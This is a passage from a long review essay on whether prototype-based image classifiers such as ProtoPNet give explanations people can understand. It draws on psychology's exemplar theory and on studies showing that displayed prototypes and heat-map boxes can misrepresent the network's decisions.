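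Rudin's alternative is a model simple enough to be its own explanation. The most convincing example is a list of three if-then rules about age and past crimes, which predicts rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS, which has more than 130 inputs. A judge can check each rule against the defendant's file. Rudin expects such models to exist for many problems, because a limited dataset usually allows many models of similar accuracy, and a large enough collection of them probably includes a simple one.

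Photographs are harder, since a rule about single pixels would be meaningless to people. Rudin concedes that computer vision has no clear definition of interpretability and proposes basing one on how people explain visual classifications to each other. Experts point to parts of an image and say why those parts matter. ProtoPNet is Rudin's main example of a network that explains classifications this way, and its prototypes and weighted similarities are "the actual computations of the model".

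The analogy with the rule list is weaker than it looks, because a judge can check whether a defendant is under 21, but a birdwatcher cannot check whether 6.499 is the right similarity score for two heads. The score comes from a feature extractor of the kind Rudin calls a black box. Rudin's objections to post hoc explanations are good reasons to put the cases inside the computation, but they don't show that people will understand the cases.

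### People also explain themselves afterwards

Two years before Rudin, Lipton listed explanation by example among the post hoc methods. Rich Caruana and colleagues proposed this method in 1999, and it retrieves similar training cases much as a twin system does. In Lipton's example, a model classifies a tumour as malignant because it treats it as similar to certain other tumours. A network with built-in comparison could produce the same display, so a person looking at the cases cannot see the difference that matters most to Rudin.

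Lipton also notes that, for all we know, people make decisions by one process and explain them by another. Doctors cite case studies to support a planned treatment, but the citations may reveal little about how they chose it. Admissions officers have credited applicants with "leadership" or "originality" when the real basis for the decision was often racial or gender discrimination. If human explanations are often post hoc, copying their form does not make a model's explanation complete or easy to interpret correctly.

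Chen and colleagues conflate reasoning with explaining. They say their network "reasons in a similar way" to people, but they compare it to how ornithologists and physicians would explain a difficult classification. ProtoPNet does at least compute its answer from the comparisons it displays, whereas we cannot assume that a doctor reached a diagnosis through the comparisons used to explain it.

Lipton's strictest test of transparency is whether a person could work through every calculation in a reasonable time. ProtoPNet fails this test because of its feature extractor, as any large image network would. A weaker test is whether each part of the model has an intuitive meaning. ProtoPNet could pass this test only if its prototypes mean something definite to the people who look at them.

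### Do people classify from remembered cases?

Psychologists have good evidence that people use remembered cases, although they disagree about how. In *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, Medin and Schaffer (1978) proposed that people classify a new object by retrieving similar examples from memory, without consulting a definition or an average of the category. They called the mechanism "a device for reasoning by analogy". This is an exemplar theory, where an exemplar is a remembered individual case.

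In their model, two objects get a similarity score between 0 and 1 for each feature, where 1 is a perfect match. Multiplying these scores gives the overall similarity. The probability of choosing a category is the total similarity to remembered cases in that category, divided by the total similarity to all remembered cases. Wang and Sabuncu's Nadaraya-Watson head computes its vote with a formula of the same form, so at least one neural design has a close counterpart in psychology.

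Medin and Schaffer illustrate the idea with coloured shapes. Suppose someone has learned four cards, two in category A and two in category B, and now sees one small red triangle. The cards below are Medin and Schaffer's, but the similarity values are invented. Each mismatch counts as 0.2, and a feature the person ignores counts as a perfect match.

| Remembered card | Category | Differs from the new card in | Similarity, attending to everything | Similarity, attending only to colour and shape |
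|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two large red triangles | A | size, number | 0.04 | 1 |
| Two large red circles | A | shape, size, number | 0.008 | 0.2 |
| One small blue circle | B | colour, shape | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Two small red triangles | B | number | 0.2 | 1 |
| **Probability of answering B** | | | **83%** | **46%** |

Both columns contain the same remembered cards, but a change in attention reverses which answer is more likely. Knowing only which cards a person remembered is therefore not enough to predict their response.

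Multiplication also allows one serious mismatch to outweigh many matches. Medin and Schaffer point out that a mannequin resembles a human being in many ways, yet nobody classifies it as one. A near-zero score for being alive brings the whole product close to zero. ProtoPNet adds its points instead, so a bird that closely matches nine of a species' prototypes can keep the points for all nine even if its beak rules that species out.

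In four experiments with geometric shapes and schematic faces, Medin and Schaffer's model fitted people's answers better than models that add up evidence from separate features, including prototype models. Medin and Schaffer argued that similarity to remembered examples could also explain two earlier results that had seemed to favour prototypes. People classify the central pattern of a category almost as well as the patterns they trained on, even if they have never seen it, and over several days they forget the trained patterns faster than the central one. In Robert Nosofsky's generalized context model of 1986, described in *The generalized context model* (2012), people also store individual examples and classify objects by their similarity to them.

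The dispute continues. *Learning from Exemplars and Prototypes in Machine Learning and Psychology* (2018) reviews the objections, including that people are unlikely to store every example they meet and use all of them each time. It also argues that the rival theories differ mathematically only in how many points represent a category. *A Rational Account of Categorization Based on Information Theory* (2026) tests another theory on Medin and Schaffer's data and notes that their model has many more adjustable parameters.

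Designers of case-based networks can cite either side of this debate, but both sides are explaining how people sort objects. Psychologists infer these theories from the answers people give, and a participant can sort an object without knowing which examples came to mind. Participants in Medin and Schaffer's experiments also classified objects themselves, whereas a user of ProtoPNet has to work out, from a set of cases, how the network classified one.

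### Similar in what respect?

The philosopher Nelson Goodman thought that similarity explained nothing by itself. In *Respects for Similarity*, Medin, Goldstone and Gentner quote his 1972 description of it as "a pretender, an imposter, a quack". Any two things share an unlimited number of properties and differ in an unlimited number of others, so calling them similar means nothing until we say in what respect. If Mary says that John is like Bill, we may not know what she means until she adds that both are keen chess players, and once we know that, the word "like" adds nothing.

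Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is flexible but argue that it is not arbitrary, because the process of comparison itself determines, in regular ways, the respects in which things are compared. People judge a raccoon and a snake to be much more similar when someone has mentioned pets. Young children asked to find another "wug" rely more on shape than children asked only to find "another one". The respects also depend on expertise, since physics students group problems by their surface features, while physicists group them by the underlying principle. Nosofsky and Johansen likewise treat similarity as dependent on context, and use shifts of attention to explain results that other psychologists had taken as evidence of rules or prototypes.

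This is a good defence of similarity as a concept in psychology, but it makes similarity harder to defend as an explanation of a neural classifier's decisions. A trained network compares cases in definite respects, because its distance is a fixed formula. The viewer, however, makes a separate comparison, in respects that depend on their own knowledge and expectations. An ornithologist and a novice could look at the same pair of birds and reach different explanations, neither of which has to match how the network compared them.

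### Why an analogy explains more than a resemblance

Some comparisons do specify the respect in which two things are alike. Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory, which Medin and colleagues summarise, distinguishes attributes, such as being red, from relations, such as being larger than something else. To understand that an atom is like the solar system, we match the nucleus with the sun and the electrons with the planets because they play corresponding roles, and we ignore the sun's heat and colour. When told that a cloud is like a sponge, five-year-olds typically explain that both are round and fluffy, while adults say that both hold water and release it later.

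The adult answer explains much more, because it connects the resemblance to something clouds and sponges do. Lawyers use precedent in the same way, since an earlier case matters for how its facts bore on the ruling. Two vectors may contain information about relations, but the distance between them is a single similarity score, which does not show the viewer which part of one case corresponds to which part of the other, or why the correspondence matters.

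Hüllermeier (2020), in *Towards Analogy-Based Explanations in Machine Learning*, proposes a modest way to add some structure. Similarity relates two objects, whereas an analogy relates four: *a* is to *b* as *c* is to *d*. If every feature runs from 0 to 1, one measure of how well a single feature fits this pattern is

fit = 1 − |(*a* − *b*) − (*c* − *d*)|

provided the two differences have the same sign. Otherwise the fit is 0. Averaging over the features gives the strength of the analogy. The size and outline scores of the six tumours on file yield these two analogies, among others:

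| Analogy | Differences in size | Differences in outline | Strength | Suggested diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| F is to D as E is to the new tumour | 0.3 and 0.3 | 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.95 | malignant |
| E is to C as F is to the new tumour | 0.4 and 0.4 | 0.2 and 0.4 | 0.90 | benign |

In the first analogy, F is larger and rougher than D, but both are malignant. The new tumour is smaller and smoother than E by a similar amount, so that difference is probably too small to make it benign. The analogy thus answers whether the remaining differences matter, which a list of neighbours leaves open. In the second analogy, however, the difference between E and C does change the diagnosis, and it resembles the difference between F and the new tumour.

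Hüllermeier's main illustration uses 172 mathematics journals, graded A*, A, B or C and described by five measures such as citations per year. The manager of a journal graded B may not be satisfied to hear that a similar journal also got a B, because the manager's journal may be slightly better. The manager would learn more from hearing that two other journals differ by about the same amount and that one got an A and the other a B. Hüllermeier notes that a degree of similarity alone does not indicate how much similarity is enough.

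Analogies are also easier to find than close neighbours. With 172 journals, there are about five million ways to choose the other three members of an analogy in order. Hüllermeier counts this abundance as an advantage, but it also makes it easy to find support for whatever answer the model gave, just as the six tumours above supported both diagnoses. Hüllermeier calls the evidence for the approach anecdotal and recommends a study with experts.

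These proportions are much weaker than Gentner's analogies. They show that two gaps are about equal, but not why a gap of that size should matter. They are also most useful when the features have names. Hüllermeier advises selecting from the original features rather than combining them into new ones, because the combinations are hard to interpret. The numbers in a network's latent space are combinations of this kind.

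### Does a part supply the respect?

Defenders of part prototypes can reply to Goodman that ProtoPNet shows the respect in which two birds are similar. For example, it draws a box around the head of one bird and shows the head of the other to indicate that their heads are similar. Chen and colleagues present this as an advantage over attention models, which highlight a region but don't provide a case to compare it with.

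The reply is partly right. If the box is accurate, it rules out the tail and most of the background, and two heads can resemble each other in fewer ways than two whole photographs can. But the heads could still match in colour, beak shape or a stripe over the eye, and the photographs could match in lighting or angle. Rudin complains that a saliency map shows which part of an image a network uses but not what the network does with it. The same complaint applies to a matching prototype, although the prototype does narrow the possibilities.

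A birdwatcher can say that two heads match because both have a pale stripe down the crown, and a companion can then look for the stripe and disagree. ProtoPNet learned from species labels alone, so it has no terms for features such as stripes. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) adds a separate method for explaining the prototypes after ProtoPNet has learned them. This extra step would be unnecessary if pointing to the matching part were enough to answer Goodman.

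### What the claims for ProtoPNet rested on

Chen and colleagues call ProtoPNet's reasoning "qualitatively similar" to that of humans, but state that they do not quantify the interpretability of its units. Other researchers had quantified this for ordinary networks by measuring how well the regions that activate a unit overlap with labelled concepts. Chen and colleagues explain that the available dataset, which covers objects and scenes, might not contain the concepts that a network learns from birds. That is a fair reason not to use that dataset, but they still had no measurement to support the claim about meaningful parts.

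The main text gives worked examples instead. For a Florida jay, the three nearest prototypes are all wings of that species, and for a cardinal they are all heads. Chen and colleagues also show the image patches closest to each of three prototypes: the heads of black-footed albatrosses, the yellow wing stripes of golden-winged warblers, and the feet of a gull. They say that the patches nearest a prototype generally share a meaning, and that prototypes with neighbours from several species usually represent background and can be removed. They don't report how often either statement holds among the 2,000 prototypes.

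The tables in the main text report accuracy. One of them also groups competing models by interpretability, under headings such as "object-level attention" and "part-level attention", and puts ProtoPNet in its own category because it offers prototypical cases as well. The groups are based on the kind of explanation each model displays. The main text describes no experiment with people, so it doesn't show whether they understand one kind of explanation better than another.

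None of the three reviewers for NeurIPS, the machine learning conference that published the paper, asked for a test with users. One found Chen and colleagues' interpretation results "a bit weak" because only one figure compared them with related methods, and on a single example. That reviewer raised the score to 6 after the authors replied. Another asked whether attention models would highlight the same regions, and suspected that people look at fewer than ten typical regions when they identify something.

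Chen and colleagues showed that a network could classify birds by comparing them with patches of training images and lose little accuracy, which was not obvious beforehand. Their examples also show that some prototypes look sensible. This is respectable evidence for a new architecture, but they had not shown that the network's measure of similarity agrees with people's, that the displayed matches account for its decisions, or that anyone can use those matches.

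Later authors have sometimes treated the matter as settled. Goel (2023), in *Investigating the duality of CBR*, describes case-based reasoning as "universally accepted as interpretable" because it is rooted in human intuition. The paper is a research plan that reports a small gain in accuracy on credit data, leaves the user study for later, and states that the project has not yet drawn any conclusions. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), which comes partly from Rudin's university, is more cautious, listing modern case-based reasoning, including neural networks, among ten open technical challenges.

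Confident wording still appears in medicine. *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable* (2025) calls prototype-based reasoning an "intuitive form of interpretability". In its example, a model predicts an intermediate risk for a patient who resembles one patient with short survival and another with moderate survival. The paper says this gives clinicians "tangible evidence" for the assessment, but they would still need to know whether the patients are alike in their disease or only in their age.

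Researchers who work on the models themselves have become more careful. Soria and colleagues show that explanations from such networks can mislead. In *Deep Prototype Learning*, a survey of medical imaging, Le, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) still credit prototypes with "intrinsic interpretability", citing the ProtoPNet paper, but write that comparison alone makes a model no more interpretable than a linear classifier. They think interpretability depends on how designers constrain the prototypes, tie them to real data and validate them.

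Validation is rare. Le and colleagues found 486 studies that used prototypes in medical imaging and analysed 101 of them closely. Many of the 101 use prototypes for purposes other than explanation, such as coping with scarce labels. Of the 26 that explain their predictions by showing cases or parts of images, only four test whether the explanations are faithful.

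## Does what the network finds similar look similar to people?

Chen and colleagues expected ProtoPNet's training to produce a "semantically meaningful" latent space, where nearby patches mean the same thing. But the training only rewards closeness that helps to tell species apart, so a separate test is needed to show whether nearby patches also look alike.

Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, state the premise as a testable claim that a ProtoPNet finds two patches similar if and only if a human does. Patches with a high similarity score should therefore always look alike to people, and patches that look alike to people should always get a high score.

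One argument is that pointing to a similar case communicates something only if both parties find the cases similar for the same reasons. Requiring a person and a network to agree on which cases are similar is a strict standard, since even two birdwatchers would not always agree. It is also lenient in one respect, because they can agree that two heads match while the person goes by shape and the network by colour.

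### A head prototype on a bird's stomach

Hoffmann and colleagues trained ProtoPNets on the bird dataset with three feature extractors. They altered photographs that the networks classified correctly, making changes too small to see and moving no colour value by more than 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. In one example, a head prototype matched the bird's head in the original photograph but the stomach in the altered one. The stomach received a higher similarity score than the head had, and the network still classified the species correctly.

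Hoffmann and colleagues show one successful example for each feature extractor in the main text and report success rates in an appendix. They took 200 correctly classified photographs and tried to shift each of the five strongest prototypes elsewhere in the picture. At least one of the five moved in 99.5% of the photographs with ResNet-18 and in 93.0% with ResNet-34.

Those rates are weak evidence about ordinary photographs, because Hoffmann and colleagues designed the changes to mislead. But they do show that a high score doesn't guarantee a visible likeness. The altered stomach still looks like a stomach, yet its vector is close to that of a head. Researchers already knew that invisible changes can make a network give the wrong label. Here the label stayed right and only the explanation went wrong, so testing accuracy on these photographs would not have revealed the problem.

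### Half the birds compressed

The other experiment used JPEG compression instead of carefully designed changes. JPEG compression makes image files smaller by discarding fine detail, and it leaves traces that people barely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues picked 100 of the 200 species at random, compressed all the training photographs of those species to 20% quality, and left the rest alone. Something similar could happen by accident if a dataset combined photographs from two sources.

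| Feature extractor | Ordinary ProtoPNet | Trained with compression, tested with the same compression | Trained with compression, tested on the originals |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 75.8% | 80.2% | 44.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 79.6% | 82.1% | 46.1% |
| VGG-19 | 76.4% | 81.1% | 49.6% |

Compression made the task easier, presumably because its traces show which half of the species list a bird belongs to. Removing it lowered the networks' accuracy by 31 to 36 percentage points. The photographs of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the entire loss came from the species whose photographs were no longer compressed. If the two halves contain about the same number of test photographs, accuracy on those species fell by roughly 63 to 72 points.

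The similarity scores fell sharply too. In the examples, a compressed photograph closely matched a sensible prototype, while the original, which looks almost the same to a person, scored much lower against it. The highest-scoring prototypes also changed, so the scores did not all fall in proportion.

This is the scanner problem from the tumour example, occurring in a real network. The explanation for a compressed photograph showed plausible pieces of birds but no sign of the compression. A viewer would probably have accepted it, although the prediction depended heavily on how the file was compressed.

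Hoffmann and colleagues describe their paper as a "call for caution" and think ProtoPNets usually give understandable decisions. Their evidence on similarity scores is mostly example images from three feature extractors and one dataset. They worry less about birds, where a nonsensical match is easy to spot, than about medical images. A doctor might look at the prototypes to learn what a disease looks like, and would have no independent way to notice that a match was wrong.

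### A zero that counts against zero

A prototype can also look right while the network uses it in a way that contradicts its appearance. In *Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks*, García-Cuesta, Manrique and Ionescu (2025) asked whether a network treats a prototype that looks like a 1 as a 1. They worked with handwritten digits and extended Li and colleagues' design, in which a decoder turns each prototype into an image.

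The clearest case was a four-prototype network that separated 0 from all other digits with 99.83% accuracy. The decoder drew the fourth prototype as a clear 0, and the 12 test images nearest to it were all zeros, which the network labelled correctly. But when García-Cuesta and colleagues converted the final weights into shares, 66% of the prototype's support went to "other digits", even though a person would take closeness to it as evidence for "0".

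The network still classified the zeros correctly because the score for each class depends on the distances to all four prototypes, so the other three could outweigh the fourth. A decoded picture shows what kind of image lies near a prototype, but not how the final layer uses that prototype. A viewer who sees only the picture will assume that the prototype counts as evidence for the class it resembles.

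In another experiment, García-Cuesta and colleagues filled the prototype layer with random numbers and kept them fixed while training the rest of the network. Accuracy was about the same, and the decoder again produced sharp digits. Training had apparently arranged the latent space around these random points. A sharp image of a prototype is therefore poor evidence that the network has discovered a typical case.

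This was a small study of one easy dataset, using the researchers' own architecture. ProtoPNet seems less prone to this problem, because its training starts each prototype with a positive weight for its own species. But *Evaluation and Improvement of Interpretability for Self-Explainable Part-Prototype Networks* (Huang, Xue and colleagues, 2022) found that the last stage of training turns some of those weights negative, so a close match with one of those prototypes lowers the score of its own species.

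### Birds recognised by car parts

Baniecki and Biecek tested whether a bird classifier needs prototypes that look like birds. In their version of ProtoViT, every prototype is a piece of a photograph of a car. With one feature extractor, this version classified birds with 85.7% accuracy, compared with 87.2% for prototypes from the bird dataset. Prototypes from bird species outside the dataset did no better than cars, at 85.6%. Using car prototypes lowered accuracy by 2.5 points with a second extractor and by 6.7 points with the smallest.

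The resulting explanations are absurd. The network's main evidence that one bird is a least auklet is the match between its eye and a headlight, which scores 3.23 out of a possible 4. Other prototypes pair a bird's belly with a headlight and black wings with black car doors. Blue parts of a lazuli bunting match blue parts of cars.

ProtoViT guarantees that each prototype is an exact copy of vectors from a real photograph, but the car version meets this guarantee as fully as the bird version, so the guarantee doesn't ensure that the matched pictures have anything relevant in common. For most bird prototypes, the latent space evidently contained a piece of a car that could work almost as well. A match to a bird's wing instead of the car door would look far more convincing, but it could still be based only on the color black.

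Baniecki and Biecek chose cars deliberately, and a ProtoViT trained in the normal way shows birds, so we can't tell from their result how often normal matches are this superficial. But the result does mean that we can't take high accuracy as a sign that matches are less superficial. They also warn of visual confirmation bias, the tendency to find a resemblance because one is looking for it, including in their own readings of the wings and doors.

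Baniecki and Biecek conclude that prototype networks are "at most explainable, but uninterpretable", which is a stronger claim than their evidence supports. The experiments show that the architecture doesn't ensure that what the network finds similar looks similar to people, but a particular trained network could still have sensible prototypes. PIP-Net is also immune to this exact substitution, because it has no projection step. In separate tests on medical images, however, a hidden mark could change PIP-Net's prediction without appearing in the explanation. For secure applications, Baniecki and Biecek suggest concept bottleneck models, which first predict features that people have named and labelled, and then predict the class from those features.

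### Does a prototype keep to one part?

Striking examples cannot show how often mismatches occur in ordinary photographs. Huang and colleagues proposed two automatic measures that use the bird dataset's labels for 15 body parts rather than people's ratings of similarity.

The consistency score is the percentage of prototypes that reliably match the same body part. For each prototype, a square of 72 by 72 pixels is drawn around the best-matching point in every test photograph of its species, and the body parts inside the square are listed. A prototype is consistent if at least one part appears in at least 80% of its lists. The stability score is the percentage of lists that stay exactly the same when random noise is added to the photographs, averaged over the prototypes.

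Suppose a network has only two prototypes, P and Q, and each has five test photographs (the data are invented).

| Photograph | P | P with noise | Q | Q with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | beak, eye | beak, eye | wing | wing |
| 2 | beak, eye | beak | wing, belly | belly |
| 3 | beak | beak | belly | belly |
| 4 | beak, eye | beak, eye | tail | wing |
| 5 | wing | wing | wing | leg |

P lands on the beak in four of the five original photographs, or 80%, so it just passes. Q lands most often on the wing, at 60%, so it fails. One of the two passes, so the consistency score is 50%. With noise, four of P's lists and two of Q's stay the same, so the stability score is (80% + 40%) / 2 = 60%.

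P passes even though one of its matches is on a wing. The square covers about a tenth of a standard input image, which is enough to include several parts of a small bird. Stability is stricter, since photograph 2 counts as a failure for P although the square still contains the beak. Both scores also assume that the location of the best match shows which pixels produced it, which is not always true.

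The main limitation of these tests is that they measure where a prototype responds but not why. A head prototype that responds to image compression would pass the consistency test as long as it always responded on the head. A high score therefore rules out only one of several possible problems, although a low score is a clear sign of trouble.

ProtoPNet's scores were low. Across five feature extractors, 15.1% to 31.6% of its prototypes were consistent, and its stability was 53.8% to 60.4%. Chen and colleagues had illustrated their model with prototypes whose nearest patches were all heads or all wings. Such prototypes exist, but most of the 2,000 match different parts of the bird in different photographs. For the yellow-billed cuckoo, Huang and colleagues show one prototype that matches the head in 97% of the photographs and another that varies between wing, belly and feet.

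Huang and colleagues then built a network with an extra training term that makes the late layers preserve the spatial layout of the early ones, which represent position more reliably. Each species' score also depends only on its own prototypes. Accuracy improved, and consistency rose to between 56.5% and 72.0%, though even the best version leaves more than a quarter of the prototypes without a stable body part.

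They report that the more accurate designs generally have more consistent prototypes. The pattern is much weaker within a single design. Of the five ProtoPNets, the two with the most consistent prototypes (31.6% and 28.3%) were the least accurate, at 78.0% each.

A network doesn't seem to need a built-in comparison for its prototypes to stay on the same part across images. *Post-hoc Part-prototype Networks* (2024) describes a method that finds part prototypes for networks trained in the ordinary way. With each of four feature extractors, its consistency score was 3.8 to 9.4 points higher than those of earlier part-prototype networks.

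Measuring any of this requires images with labelled parts, which most datasets lack. *Tell me why* (2025) therefore adapts both scores to FunnyBirds, a set of computer-generated birds whose parts are known exactly.

### Why purity gives a better impression

Nauta and colleagues, who designed PIP-Net, used a different measure called purity. It is the share of matched patches that show the same body part, taken from the ten training images that best match a prototype. If nine patches show a beak and one shows a wing, purity is 90%. Purity covers only these best matches, and users will often see weaker ones. The same prototype might land on the beak in only half of all photographs, in which case it would fail Huang and colleagues' test.

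Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025), in *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, retrained ProtoPNet, PIP-Net and ProtoPool with the same feature extractor and compared them on 22 measures. ProtoPool is a variant of ProtoPNet in which several species can share a prototype. All three did poorly on the paper's version of the consistency score. PIP-Net did slightly better than the others, but its result was well below the purity reported in the original PIP-Net study. Schlinge and colleagues conclude that a prototype may stand for one coherent thing in a single image but typically stands for several across the test set.

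PIP-Net was clearly the most robust. Its prototypes shifted least when Schlinge and colleagues slightly changed the brightness, contrast and colour of the photographs and added noise, blur and mild compression.

They also tried to remove the prototypes that represent background, as Chen and colleagues had suggested. ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds went from 70.2% to 69.1%, which is within the variation between runs. The remaining prototypes behaved much as before, which suggests that the procedure had not found the right ones to remove.

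These results probably understate what carefully tuned models can do. PIP-Net normally divides an image into a 28 by 28 grid, but Schlinge and colleagues used a 7 by 7 grid for every model, so each of PIP-Net's cells covered more of the bird. PIP-Net's accuracy was about 8% lower than originally reported, and the other two models' accuracy was 5–10% lower. The comparison between designs is more informative than the absolute scores.

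### Can training close the gap?

Hoffmann and colleagues tested remedies for the problems they found in both experiments. To stop prototypes from moving, they included subtly altered images in training, a standard way of making networks more robust. The share of photographs in which they could shift a leading prototype dropped from 99.5% to 34.0% with ResNet-18, and from 93.0% to 27.0% with ResNet-34. But accuracy on ordinary photographs also fell, from 75.8% to 56.3% with ResNet-18 and from 79.6% to 58.8% with ResNet-34, a loss few people would accept for a more reliable explanation.

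Compression was much easier to deal with. They compressed each training photograph with a probability of 50%, whatever its species, so that compression no longer indicated the species. Accuracy was then between 74.6% and 76.6% on compressed test photographs and between 76.3% and 77.7% on the originals, close to that of an ordinary ProtoPNet. The similarity scores also became steadier, though some erratic changes remained. But this remedy only works for a problem that someone has already identified, and a hospital that hadn't noticed the difference between its scanners would not think of randomising brightness.

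PIP-Net's early training on altered copies of the same image is a more general remedy. This training is self-supervised, so it needs no class labels. According to Nauta and colleagues, prototypes learned this way "correlate better with human vision".

The method mainly addresses one half of Hoffmann and colleagues' condition. Two copies of a patch look alike to a person, and training makes the network treat them alike, at least for the kinds of alteration used in training. The method gives much less protection against the opposite error, in which patches that look different activate the same prototype. Another part of the training makes the network use all its prototypes, which discourages it from grouping everything together, but one prototype can still match both a wing and a twig. This fits the results of Schlinge and colleagues, who found good robustness and poor consistency in the same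 model.

*Personalized Interpretability* (2025) reports that users of PIP-Net frequently find prototypes that match no clear concept, and proposes letting users help correct them. *PiPS* (2026) adjusts prototypes for purity without user input, using an already trained network that labels the regions of an image. Its before-and-after pictures show that the adjusted prototypes represent much more uniform parts. Purity is a reasonable goal, but once it becomes the training target, a high purity score is no longer independent evidence that people will understand the result.

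### Can a better display close it?

The remaining remedies try to show viewers what the network treats as similar, even if people would judge similarity differently. *This Looks Like Those* (Ma, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) shows several examples for each prototype. It represents each prototype as a ball in latent space instead of a single point. Every patch inside the ball gets the same similarity score, so the display can show any of the training patches in it without misrepresenting the calculation.

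The male ruby-throated hummingbird shows why this helps. A standard ProtoPNet matched one red throat with another, and a birdwatcher would assume that the colour was decisive, since it distinguishes the male from the female. The version with balls showed several patches for its corresponding prototype, some with red throats and some with grey. The patches seemed to share a grey head and the transition to a white breast. The comparison shows how easily a single example suggests the wrong feature, though it doesn't prove that the standard network ignored the red, because the two networks were trained separately.

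Each ball must be large enough to contain training patches but small enough that those patches have much in common. In one experiment with 202 prototypes, only about 61 balls contained any training patches at the smallest starting radius, and discarding the empty ones lowered accuracy by about four points. With a larger radius, all 202 contained patches. At suitable sizes, accuracy was about the same as for the original designs.

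Ma and colleagues also tested the display on people recruited online. Participants saw explanations for the model's two leading species and had to say which one it had chosen. Those shown single examples were right 51.5% of the time, which is no better than guessing. Those shown several examples did better, at 62.1%, but were still wrong on nearly four questions out of ten.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that their method still doesn't state what the examples have in common. The viewer has to work it out, and will only find features that people can see. If the examples were all compressed images of birds, the viewer would see only that they were all birds.

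*This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* offers reasons in words and numbers. It alters a photograph in five ways, changing its hue, saturation, contrast, shape or texture, and measures how the similarity score responds at the same place in the image:

importance = score for the original − score for the altered version

Suppose a hypothetical match scores 6.0. If changing the hue lowers the score to 5.8, and smoothing away the texture instead lowers it to 3.0, then hue has an importance of 0.2 and texture 3.0. Averaging these values over the training photographs shows how much each property matters to the prototype in general. Photographs that match the prototype well count for more in this average, because the score hardly changes under any alteration when the prototype isn't in the picture.

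One prototype of the spotted catbird shows a green patch, so a person would expect it to match other green birds, but it closely matched a differently coloured patch on another species. According to the importance scores, the match depended on texture, contrast and shape, and hue was not important, so the network was apparently responding to the spots. Other prototypes may also produce surprising matches, because people judge similarity largely by shape, while some experiments have found that networks trained on ImageNet, as ProtoPNet's feature extractors are, rely heavily on texture. Other experiments found that networks relied more on shape or colour, so it is safest to measure which features matter for each prototype.

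This method comes closest to identifying how two patches are similar, and because it measures how the score changes, it doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the pictures. But it can describe similarity only in terms of the five properties its designers chose. Smoothing might well have detected the compression traces in Hoffmann and colleagues' networks, but the explanation would have listed them under "texture", and a viewer would have thought of feathers. Ma and colleagues similarly object that someone can know texture matters without knowing which texture. They regard their several examples as a complement to the importance scores, which makes sense because the scores can narrow the match to texture and the examples can help a viewer see which texture it is.

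## Do the cases and regions shown account for the decision?

ProtoPNet computes its answer from similarity scores, but the viewer sees a box on the new photograph, a box on a training photograph and a short list of the strongest matches. Separate steps draw the boxes and shorten the list, and neither affects the prediction. The explanation can therefore mislead even when the network does decide by comparing patches with prototypes, because the boxes can surround the wrong pixels and the list can leave out matches that determined the prediction.

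### Which pixels does a match depend on?

ProtoPNet's heat map spreads each of its 49 scores over a square of 32 by 32 pixels, but the vector behind each score can depend on pixels outside that square. The pixels that can affect a unit form its receptive field, which grows with every layer. If each filter is three units wide, a unit in the first layer depends on 3 by 3 pixels, one in the second on 5 by 5 and one in the third on 7 by 7. The network also halves the grid's width five times, from 224 pixels to 7 cells. Each halving doubles the distance in pixels between neighbouring units, so later filters widen the receptive field by more. After dozens of layers, a single cell's receptive field can cover the whole photograph.

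Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues (2024) calculated in *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* that the average receptive field at the comparison stage was 100% of the image in most of the networks that earlier part-prototype models used. The smallest, in VGG19, was about 70%. They also point out that the method for drawing the heat map ignores how the network is built. If a designer swapped the rows and columns of the grid just before the comparison, every prototype would keep the same highest score and the prediction would not change, but the heat map would highlight the wrong part of the bird. Interpolation also turns 49 scores into a smooth map of 50,176 pixel values, so a non-expert may think the network rated each pixel separately.

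*Sanity checks and improvements for patch visualisation in prototype-based image classification* (Xu-Darme, Quénot and colleagues, 2023) notes that ProtoPNet's own code calculates the receptive field but never uses it. The paper also gives evidence that the receptive field overstates the problem, since it includes pixels with almost no influence. In a ProtoPNet built on ResNet-50, blanking out less than 2% of a prototype's image removed on average more than four fifths of its similarity score, if the pixels were well chosen. With VGG19, or in a ProtoTree, it took about 7%. So matches often depend mainly on a small area, but the box may not surround it.

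### Changing only what lies outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, tested the boxes directly. For each test photograph of a bird, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10% of its heat map. They then altered only the pixels outside the box, in 40 small steps designed to lower that prototype's score. If the box contained everything the score depended on, the score would not change.

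One of the four designs tested, TesNet, resembles ProtoPNet but projects each patch vector onto the prototype instead of measuring the distance between them.

| Design | Change in the box's location | Drop in the similarity score | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4%, 68.2% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6%, 75.8% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8%, 76.0% |
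| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5%, 70.4% |

The change in location is 1 minus the ratio of the area the old and new boxes share to the total area they cover. A square box that slides sideways by about a seventh of its width changes location by 24% on this measure, so the average ProtoPNet box did not move far. But its similarity score fell by almost a quarter, although nothing inside the original box had changed. Like Hoffmann and colleagues' altered photographs, these backgrounds are worst cases, and an ordinary change of background would probably have a smaller effect. Still, they show that the box does not contain all the evidence.

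TesNet's scores hardly changed, even after Sacha and colleagues removed the special terms from its training, so they attribute its robustness mainly to the projection. This seems plausible, because ProtoPNet's logarithm turns a tiny change in distance into a large change in score when the match is close.

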